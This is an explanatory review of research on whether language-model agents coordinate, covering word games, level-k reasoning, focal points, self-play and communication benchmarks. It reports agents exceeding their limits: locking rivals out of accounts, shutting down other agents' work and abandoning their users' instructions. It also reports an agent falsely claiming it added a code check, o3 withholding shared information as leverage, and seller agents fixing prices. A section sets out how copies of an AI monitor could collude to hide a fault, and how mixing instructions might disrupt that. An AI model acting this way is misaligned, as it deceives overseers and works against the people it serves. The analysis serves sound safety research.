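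Rocca and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify the errors in the models' written reasoning. When only one player knew the other's profession, the most common errors were misjudging what the other player knew and ignoring what the prompt said about it. Some models mistook private knowledge for shared knowledge. One model playing a tailor stated that the surgeon knew it was a tailor, though the prompt said the opposite, and chose "fabric". When neither player knew the other's profession, models often assumed that the word closest to their own profession would stand out to everyone. A model playing a carpenter picked "sawdust" because it thought the other player might use the same logic, although the other player didn't know it was paired with a carpenter.

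In many other games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly and still failed to match. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, offers three possible explanations. Models may lack the ability, may have it but use it only when prompted, or may represent others' beliefs internally without using those representations to choose an action. The survey finds support for the second explanation in experiments where prompting a model to think about the other player helps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement when neither player knew the other's profession is consistent with this. But a reminder is often not enough. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports that instructing 16 vision-language models to reason at a particular order of belief did not reliably change their behaviour.

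The word game has several weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested on scenarios it had written, which may have made the intended words easier for it to find, and it also judged the reasoning. It was the only large frontier model in the test. The others were a lightweight Gemini model and open models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about other companies' best systems. The expected word is also debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. "Bicycle" is the odd one out, but "stitches" also stands out because it links "fabric" and "scalpel". A pair could reason correctly about each other's ignorance and still disagree about which word is more prominent.

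### How many steps do models reason?

In one guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, averaging 50. Each higher level responds to the one below, so level 1 picks 33, level 2 picks 22, and level 3 picks about 15. If it is common knowledge that all players are rational, everyone picks 0. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) reports that people usually reason one or two steps. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a study in which leading models guessed about 18, compared with 37 for people. The models' guess falls between levels 2 and 3.

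A player's guess depends on how far they expect others to reason as well as how far they can reason themselves, so a low guess doesn't reveal the player's own limit. Someone capable of ten steps should still pick 22 if everyone else picks 33. In an experiment described in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. Models may also guess low because they learned the textbook answer from their training data.

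Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, avoided both problems by modifying the games and controlling what each model knew about its opponent. In one game, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other also gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70 and each higher level asks for 2 less, down to 50 at level 10, so each level has its own action.

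When told their opponent's level, three of the four models chose the right action in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game, at depths of up to ten steps. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 41 to 54 percent of trials, but it was nearly always within one step of the right action. It calculated each best response correctly but stopped one step early at the deeper levels.

The models were much less reliable when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even with the most informative records, accuracy was 81 to 91 percent in the game above, 10 to 18 percent in an auction and under 3 percent in a bargaining game. These models can follow a long chain of reasoning when told how long it should be, but they are often bad at inferring the right length from another player's behaviour, which they would have to do in a coordination game with an unfamiliar agent.

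Reasoning more deeply than the situation requires doesn't necessarily help. *Not Yet* (2026) describes tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields. People beat the language models partly because they more often reasoned to a suitable intermediate depth. Reasoning beyond that depth gave no clear advantage.

Depth may also be a fixed habit instead of a response to the game. Teo tested the older Qwen 2.5 models in a ten-round game in which players contribute to a shared pot. People's contributions usually decline over the rounds, but the models' stayed level or rose. A player reasoning backwards from the end would contribute less in a round known to be the last, but the models didn't. Better models may behave differently, since Teo cites a test of 25 models in which models did defect in the last round.

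### Nearly common knowledge remains untested

No published experiment appears to have tested language models on Rubinstein's electronic mail game, or varied the depth of their mutual knowledge in a coordination game. Rocca and colleagues varied who knew which profession, but they always told both players who knew what and treated this as common knowledge. When neither player knew the other's profession, for example, the prompt told both that "neither knows" and that both were aware of this. Their results therefore show how models handle clearly stated ignorance, but not what a model does when it is unsure whether the other player received a message.

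*Beyond Memorization* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it gives models the muddy children puzzle, a version of the puzzle about diners with sauce on their faces, in which each child has to learn from the others' earlier answers. But the model only has to answer a question about its own forehead. It loses nothing by acting alone and doesn't have to predict whether another player will join it.

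Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013) made this kind of comparison with people in *You Better Play 7*. They compared mutual with common knowledge of a piece of advice in a weak-link game, where the lowest choice in the group limits everyone's reward. A similar comparison for language models could use the joint project at c = 2. One pair of agents would have a single message with no reply, which allows them to join in equilibrium, while another pair would have no limit on confirmations, which rules out joining in equilibrium. If the models join equally often in both versions, they aren't responding to the difference that matters in theory. The researchers would need to disguise the story, since a model that recognises Rubinstein's game might repeat the published answer.

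### What mistakes about knowledge do to coordination

Mistaking private knowledge for shared knowledge can help agents coordinate. If Ann and Bob both make this mistake in the joint project with endless confirmations, c = 2 and a loss rate of 1 percent, each joins whenever it knows that conditions are good. The project then succeeds in 99 percent of the cases where conditions are good. Careful reasoners could follow this plan only if they committed to it in advance.

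Careful agents can also join if they think the mistake is common enough. Let s be the probability that an agent makes it, and suppose a careful Bob has received one message. Ann joins with probability s because of the mistake. If she is careful, the most he can hope for is that she joins when she has received his confirmation, which has a probability of 0.497. He therefore needs

s + 0.497(1 − s) ≥ 2/3,

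which means s must be at least about 0.34. At that level, there is an equilibrium in which careful agents join once Bob has a message and Ann has a confirmation. Below it, they stay out however many messages arrive. This is the same kind of limit that Strzalecki found for agents that reason only a few steps.

If the mistake is less common, it causes losses. At s = 0.2, careful agents always stay out and mistaken ones still join. When conditions are good, both agents join only 4 percent of the time, and one joins alone 32 percent of the time. Two careful agents would never succeed or lose anything. The same happens between two copies of one model if the model makes the mistake in only some conversations. Rocca and colleagues' error rates can't be used as estimates of s, because they come from a different game and mostly from smaller models.

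Reasoning about the other agent can also fail before it produces a decision. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes groups of models trying to guess a target number together. Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length, often reasoned in circles about how the others were modelling it. Sometimes it identified the regress as endless and chose a simple rule instead. Such a rule could prevent the unravelling, but only if the other agents settle on a compatible one.

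A developer therefore can't assume that shallow reasoning will keep agents coordinated or prevent them from colluding. The effect may also change when the developer updates a model or gives it more time to think. The fourth-order scores in You and colleagues' test rose from 20 to 60 percent with extended thinking. After such a change, an agent that used to join because it overlooked possible gaps in its partner's knowledge might notice them and stay out.

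## Can language-model agents coordinate without communicating?

Two agents can know the same facts and still fail to coordinate, because several options may be equally good. Suppose Ann and Bob each name a number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and win a prize if they name the same one. Matching on any number is an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't determine which number Ann should choose, and players who choose at random match only 1 time in 100. People do much better because they tend to choose focal points, such as 1, 50 or 100.

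An option can stand out because it is the only one with or without some feature, or because it lies in the middle or at one end of a range. If Ann looks at the ends and Bob looks at the middle, each finds an option that stands out, but they choose different ones. Copies of one language model have the same training, so they should agree about what stands out more often than two people do.

### Picking the same option

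Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that economists had previously asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options for one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. One version of the instructions simply told players to pick an option, another told them to guess a partner's choice, and a third told them that both would earn points only if they chose the same option.

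Each group's score is the probability that two of its answers, drawn at random, are the same, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and with five options the maximum is 5. The table shows average scores for people and for two families of open models, which anyone can download.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
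| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People scored close to 1 when just picking, since their tastes differ, and much higher when trying to match. The instruction to coordinate raised their score by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. It raised the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29, so most of the models' agreement was already there when they were just picking.

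When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions. Models from one family agree with each other more, and the Llama models on their own scored higher than people. (The paper's text says that people also beat the single families there, which doesn't fit these averages.)

The models did worst where people shared a cultural reference. Asked to choose a prize from champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. Models scored 2.71 when trying to coordinate and 2.80 when just picking. Offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, while models tended to take whichever came first. A prompt that recommended the option most unlike the others led the models to choose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and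 they then matched each other about as often as people did.

More reasoning didn't help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option in the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists. In a question about years, some models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number among the options, while people more often chose 2000.

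In Nottingham, a prompt about culture raised the Llama score to 2.66 and the Qwen score to 2.31, both above the people's 2.18. The prompt told models that they and their partner were both from the city and should choose what people there would like. But the models still coordinated less well with people than people did with each other. When the researchers mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with those of people trying to coordinate in Nottingham, the score fell by 0.87 with the plain prompt and by 0.49 with the culture prompt.

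### Copies that know they are copies

Aharon and colleagues told models that their partner was another language model, but not which one. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in self-play, where separate instances of one model play each other, and told them that every other player was running the same model. The copies played about 53,000 one-off games without communicating. The two-player games had two to ten actions, and the researchers rotated the labels to limit the effect of any preference for the first action listed.

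Each result is a score from −1 to 1. Let a be the players' combined payoff, O the best combined payoff in the game, and N the combined payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, meaning the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. If a is at least N, the score is

(a − N)/(O − N).

If a is below N, the researchers instead divide a − N by the distance from N to the worst combined payoff. A score of 0 therefore matches the worst symmetric equilibrium, and a score of −1 is the worst possible outcome.

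Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1, the best joint outcome, in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The remaining 11 were open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Two of these, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored 0.7 to 0.9 in two games that reward both players for cooperating.

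These scores don't prove that the models reasoned about each other's beliefs, because the worst symmetric equilibrium is easy to beat. Suppose two copies of a model each earn 1 if they choose the same one of ten options. In the worst symmetric equilibrium they choose at random and match a tenth of the time, so N is 0.2. Any habit that leads both copies to the same option gives them a total of 2 and a score of 1. In Ann and Bob's Prisoner's Dilemma, N is 0 and O is 4, so a model that always cooperates also scores 1 against itself, even if it never considers who its partner is. Researchers could separate habit from reasoning by running the same games with models that believe they face a different partner.

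### Choosing differently

Habits that help copies of a model match can hurt them when they have to choose different actions. In games that reward different choices, several of the open models scored below −0.5, closer to the worst outcome than to the equilibrium. Some also did badly when both players wanted to match but preferred different options. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in that game.

Better reasoning alone can't solve the problem. Copies with the same prompt and the same information choose each option with the same probability. If there are two options and each copy chooses the first with probability p, they choose differently with probability

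2p(1 − p) ≤ 1/2.

Tossing a coin already achieves 1/2 and is the symmetric equilibrium. In the simplest game of this kind, identical copies therefore can't average above 0.

Gemini 3.5 Flash nevertheless averaged 1.00 across the games with six actions, including the one that rewards different choices. This is probably because its copies weren't quite identical. The paper's discussion says the copies had no player number to break the tie, but its description of the method says the researchers queried them as Players 1 and 2. A capable model can use those numbers to decide which copy takes which action.

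Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested two copies of a Qwen model on both kinds of problem. In one setting, the copies had to collect eight balls within ten steps, each choosing a ball at every step without seeing the other's choice. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one copy chose it, and in the other, only if both did. The researchers proved that two agents choosing among K balls with the same probabilities collide at least 1/K of the time. A perfect run in the first version takes four steps, with eight, six, four and two balls remaining, so its probability is at most

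7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

Matching has no such limit. The researchers labelled one copy Leader and the other Follower, and compared several prompts in this setting and two similar ones. The table shows how often the copies took all eight targets in time with three of the prompts.

| What the prompt asks each copy to do | Must choose differently | Must match |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 97% |
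| Predict the other copy and respond to that | 73% | 87% |
| Work out a division of labour from the task and the roles | 99% | 100% |

When the copies had to match, each predicted the other's choice with more than 90 percent accuracy, although they did even better without making predictions. Accuracy fell to about 30 percent when they had to choose differently. Labels alone didn't help, because "Leader" doesn't specify which ball to take. The third prompt worked because it instructed both copies to put the targets in a standard order and divide them by role. This is good evidence that copies can follow a shared rule, but the researchers had supplied much of the rule.

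Stronger models sometimes find a rule for coordinating if they can try repeatedly. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) arranged copies of a model in a ring and told each to pick a different colour from its neighbours. With two colours and an odd number of copies, at least one pair of neighbours had to clash by picking the same colour. Weaker models kept switching colour at the same time and clashing again. OpenAI's o3 learned to wait a turn before switching. In a small additional test, GPT-5.1 used the copies' ID numbers, so that the copy with the lowest number switched and the others stayed.

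Players can also use features of the situation to work out who should do what. In another of Aharon and colleagues' games, two players sit at different places on a board and separately decide which of them should get each of several discs. If they agree about a disc, its new owner earns its value, and if they disagree, both lose points. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player. When its choices were paired with those people had made in an earlier experiment, the combined payoff was about 61, compared with 51 for pairs of people.

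### Larger groups

Sinishaw and colleagues also tested two teams of two or three copies each, with every copy choosing separately. They tested only the open models because of the cost of including Gemini and GPT-5.6. One game rewards both teams when they split their choices among the actions in similar proportions. With two actions, Gemma 4 e4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B tied for the best score, 0.13. With three actions, Gemma's score fell to −0.12, whereas two-player scores were largely stable from two actions to ten. In a team, each extra action adds many more ways for the other copies to divide, while a copy with one partner has only one choice to predict.

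People have trouble with larger groups too, but they partly adapt. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), 2 to 17 players each submit a number and try to make the total equal a hidden target within 15 rounds. After each round, players learn either how far off the total was or only whether it was too high or too low. If three players are 30 short and each adds 30, they overshoot by 60, so each should add only 10. On average, groups of people corrected by about 0.77 times the error, and groups of models by about 1.39 times.

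| Average rounds needed with exact feedback | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 players | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4–7 players | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| 10–17 players | 11.1 | 11.6 |

The best models were close to people in speed, but most were slower. But when players learned only whether the total was too high or too low, nearly all the models beat people in the smallest groups. With exact feedback, 19 percent of people in the largest groups kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model did this. The models in the experiment, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, are now old.

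If the total is 30 too low, three copies of a model can correct it by each adding 10, so they don't need separate roles. But if the total is 1 too low and the players must use whole numbers, exactly one copy has to add 1 while the others keep their numbers, so the copies again need a way to act differently.

If copies of a model interact many times, the group may settle on an option that a single copy would be less likely to choose. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) simulated copies that met in random pairs and earned points for choosing the same one of two words. Each copy remembered its last five meetings. Nearly all groups reached agreement, although the copies were not instructed to agree as a group. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on one particular word in 60 percent of runs with 3 agents,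 72 percent with 10, 98 percent with 100, and every run with 1,000.

In another case, single copies of a Llama model preferred one word, while groups of six or more favoured the other. A developer who tested only one copy would have predicted the wrong outcome. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large groups of Llama agents sometimes failed to agree on two of the eleven word pairs.

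### Models from different developers

Models from different companies agree on some focal points, but not reliably. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a small test that its author posted online, gave 75 short prompts to five leading models of 2025, each from a different company. It reports that each model matched an average of 1.64 to 1.84 of the other four per prompt, so a pair agreed about 43 percent of the time. All five answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10, but Grok 4 answered "Grok" when asked for an AI model.

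A reader objected that the agreement might come from shared biases rather than reasoning about the other models. The author replied that Claude's written reasoning showed it looking for an answer that other models would choose. Both may be right, because a model can think about its partner and still give the answer it would have given anyway. Telling models to coordinate produced only small gains in Aharon and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that this often happens.

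Models can also adopt conventions that other models are unlikely to arrive at. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose convention was consistent but arbitrary. In Maini and colleagues' game, mixing models from three developers made the agents' behaviour more varied but didn't improve results. With exact feedback, mixed groups of four or more used all 15 rounds in every game, while groups of four to seven DeepSeek-V3 agents needed as few as 8.1 on average.

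*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games, most repeated over several rounds. Coordination rates were fairly similar, at 62 to 85 percent, but cooperation in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Cooperation rates also changed between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. An agent that assumed a newer model from the same company would act as it does could be badly wrong. The comparison is weaker evidence of how the most capable models treat each other, because nine of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only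 against fixed strategies such as always defecting.

### Habits in place of shared knowledge

According to the argument from copies, two instances of a model will coordinate because each can predict the other. The experiments give more support to the idea that copies make the same choices because they have the same habits, which may be enough for collusion.

Suppose two AI monitors are copies and check the same cases. Each gains 1 if both keep quiet about a fault and loses 2 if it keeps quiet alone. Tests of a single copy show that it keeps quiet in half of all cases, which could happen in two ways:

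| How each copy decides | Both keep quiet | Only one keeps quiet | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random in every case | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| By a detail that both copies can see | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |

In the second row, the detail works like the green light that Ann and Bob used to decide when to join. Neither copy has to know anything about the other. A developer couldn't tell the two rows apart from the average rate of silence alone, but could by running each case several times and checking whether the copy always gave the same answer.

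This kind of matching depends on what the copies see. For instance, a habit of choosing the first option leads two copies to the same choice only if their lists are in the same order. Giving the monitors differently worded instructions, or showing them the evidence in different orders, might therefore disrupt the matching, but would do less if the copies respond to the content of the case.

A plan in which one monitor distracts the auditor while the other hides the fault is harder for copies of the same model, because they have to take different roles. But a capable model could assign those roles using only names such as Monitor 1 and Monitor 2, as Gemini probably did with player numbers.

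## Does communication make language-model agents coordinate reliably?

Copies of a model often choose the same action by habit, but they have trouble choosing different ones. Talking should help, since one agent can say what it will do and the others can adjust. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with the dining philosophers problem from computer science. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both forks next to it to eat. If all five pick up the fork on the same side, the group deadlocks, with each agent holding one fork and waiting for another.

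In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, messages didn't prevent deadlock. When agents acted simultaneously, GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25 percent without messages to 65 percent with them. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 55 to 60 percent, and Grok 4.1's fell from 70 to 60 percent. Each agent wrote its message while choosing its action, and its neighbours read the message one step later, so a message like "I will grab my left fork" arrived too late to help. The agents also often didn't do what they had announced.

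The revised version adds more models and lets some agents talk for several rounds before anyone acts. The table shows the results for five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Condition | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|
| No messages | 90% |
| No messages, but a memory of the last five steps | 90% |
| One round of messages | 87% |
| Three rounds before acting | 0% |
| Five rounds before acting | 5% |
| No messages, but a prompt that says which fork to take first | 0% |

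Players that chose at random deadlocked only 13 percent of the time, so Gemini's shared habits were worse than no strategy at all.

The two versions reach different conclusions from compatible results. In the revision, a single round of messages still fails to prevent deadlock, which rose from 77 to 93 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. But Hasan and BusiReddyGari now blame the rules of the interaction instead of the models. The published prompts suggest that agents with one round still wrote their messages alongside their actions, so the one-round and three-round games also differ in whether agents can read one another's messages before acting. The 0 percent figure comes from 20 games with one model, so the true rate could be as high as about 16 percent.

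Talking before acting can help agents coordinate. Suppose two copies of an agent must choose different options out of two, and each announces one at random. If the announcements differ, both stick to them, and otherwise they announce again. With three rounds of announcements, they clash only if they match in every round and again when they act, which happens 1 time in 16. If they act without announcing first, they clash half the time.

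### Agreeing on what the words mean

Agents can also receive each other's messages in time and still misunderstand them. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on small mazes. In the paired version, two copies of a model each saw a map with half the squares hidden. Together, the maps showed the whole maze, and the agents had to agree on every move. The researchers also gave both maps to a single agent to check that the model could combine them.

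Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone. Since most could at least partly solve the mazes from the two half-maps, misunderstanding the task isn't the main cause of the drop. In one conversation, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. Neither noticed the mismatch at first because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. The partner then reported a wall at (1,2), and the first agent abandoned a move because it thought they both meant the same square. Unlike the players in Rubinstein's game, who doubt whether a message arrived, these agents received every message and had no doubts, but their beliefs about the maze were incompatible.

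A good opening message prevented many such mistakes. OpenAI's o3 opened by stating its coordinate system, listing every square on its map and asking for the missing ones. GPT-4.1 mini opened by vaguely describing the squares around the start. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, two copies of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39. A mixed pair averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's looser style. The score also rose substantially when o3 wrote only the opening message and a second GPT-4.1 mini then replaced it.

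### Acting on what the other agent said

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 real software projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code. The features were compatible, but usually affected overlapping parts of the program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time, but could not see each other's files. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

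Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

Messages reduced merge conflicts, where both agents change the same lines, but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the rest. One pair divided the lines correctly but still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

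Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and judged the main cause of each:

- In 42 percent, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it weren't.
- In 32 percent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a promise its partner couldn't check.
- In 26 percent, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, for example because one ignored a direct question.

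These judgements cover a small sample, but they suggest that missing messages did not cause most of the failures. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent warning its partner that adding a whole section of code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section. In another case, an agent promised to add a check at specific lines and later reported that it was done, but the merged program didn't contain the check. Its partner couldn't read the code, so it had no way to find out.

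### Withholding help that costs nothing

In those tasks, an agent might break a promise because the work is hard. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed most of that difficulty. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from others to complete their tasks. A public directory listed who held what. Asking and sharing were free, and agents kept whatever they shared. They were told to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

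The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition the system made every request, so the agents mainly had to answer, and in the other it answered every request, so they only had to ask and submit their work. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the simple program's total.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
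| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The o3 agents could ask for information and use it, but they often didn't share their own. They mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage in about 39 percent of their private notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did in theirs. Paying agents a small bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output. These results are good evidence that o3 withheld information deliberately.

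Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini's problem as a lack of cooperation, but the evidence for this is weaker. The model answered 95 percent of requests when nothing was automated. It did badly only when the system sent requests to every possible holder in every round, so it may simply have handled the large number of requests poorly.

The directory made clear who could help whom, but the o3 agents treated a common task as a negotiation. Shared knowledge of the facts was therefore not enough for them to coordinate reliably.

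### A channel that helped before anyone had read a message

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which agents repeatedly chose whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by staying peaceful while the opponent attacked. Both did better if neither attacked than if both did. In the two-agent games, 65 percent ended in an attack when the agents had no public channel for messages, compared with 42.5 percent when they had one.

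Chupilkin attributes the difference between games with and without a communication channel to signalling and reciprocity, and the agents mentioned trust more often in their notes when they could communicate. But an agent could read the other's message only in the next period. Attacks ended 34 games with a channel, 33 of them in the first period, and 52 games without one, 51 of them in the first period. The whole difference therefore arose before any agent had read a message.

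The number of games in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, while the number with one attacker hardly changed, from 25 to 27. The agents may have held off attacking at first because they expected to reassure each other later, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have made them more cooperative in general. Researchers could test this by offering a channel and then not delivering any messages.

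A promise of peace is also weak evidence in this game, because even an agent that plans to attack wants its opponent to stay peaceful. Promises are more believable in the joint project. If Ann plans to stay out, she gains nothing by persuading Bob to join, so she has little reason to promise to join unless she means it.

### Why do some large teams work?

These failures seem hard to reconcile with the success of the roughly 10,000 agents that took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents worked in separate groups and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect useful ideas from the groups and add them to other agents' prompts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says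 the agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

That arrangement avoids many of the problems above. The agents had one goal and one principal (the person or organisation they work for), and a central process passed on what each group had learned. If one group followed a bad idea, the others could carry on. A computer could check any proof an agent claimed to have found, so nobody had to trust the agent's report.

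Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) allows a more direct comparison. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the team used about four times as much computation and could search anywhere, whereas the independent agents had to stay in each project's core code. Within that code, both methods found flaws at a similar rate per unit of computation. The forum let agents build tools and specialise, but much of the team's advantage came from its freedom to search outside the core code.

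Those agents could also succeed without relying on one another's work. Coordination was harder when Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together. Agents built on older models often produced conflicting changes and abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files, and only Claude Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of its changes. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

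Being able to communicate doesn't ensure that agents share the information that matters, either. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

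Anthropic also tested agents without a common goal, after seeing similar behaviour in real deployments. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote scripts that shut down one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In some Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to choose the language, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Better coordination among agents can therefore be worse for the people they work for.

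Agents acting as sellers had less trouble coordinating. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and even without one they matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

### When do messages create near-common knowledge?

A single message without a reply can bring Ann and Bob close to common knowledge, but only if Bob understands it as Ann intended. She also has to expect him to act on it. Suppose the message arrives with probability 0.99, Bob understands it with probability 0.8, and he then does his part with probability 0.8. Ann's confidence that he will join is

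0.99 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.63,

which is below the 2/3 she needs when c = 2. A perfect network would raise it only to 0.64.

Extra messages can help when the doubt is about whether the plan was understood. Suppose Bob always does his part if he understands the plan, but understands it only 60 percent of the time and can't tell when he has it wrong. After sending a single message, Ann is only 59 percent confident that Bob will do his part, so she stays out. Now suppose Bob restates the plan, Ann replies "correct" if he has it right, and the exchange ends there. Ann joins if she has sent that reply, and Bob joins if he has received it. When Ann sends the reply, she is 99 percent confident that Bob will join, and if Bob receives it, he is certain that she will. The project then succeeds in about 58 percent of the cases where conditions are good (0.99³ × 0.6), instead of never.

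This works because each message settles a particular question and both agents know which message is the last. The discussions in *DPBench* had a similar structure, since the prompt gave agents the number of rounds. The coding agents in *CooperBench* had no agreed end to their conversations, so an agent that got no answer had to guess whether its partner had missed the question, disagreed or was busy. The agents rarely confirmed explicitly who would do what, though some successful pairs did.

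In the maze and coding tasks, agents mostly failed by going ahead as if they and their partners had the same plan, when restating the plan or looking at the other's work would have shown that they didn't. None of these experiments reproduces the opposite failure, Rubinstein's unravelling, in which careful agents stay out because they can't be sure what others know.
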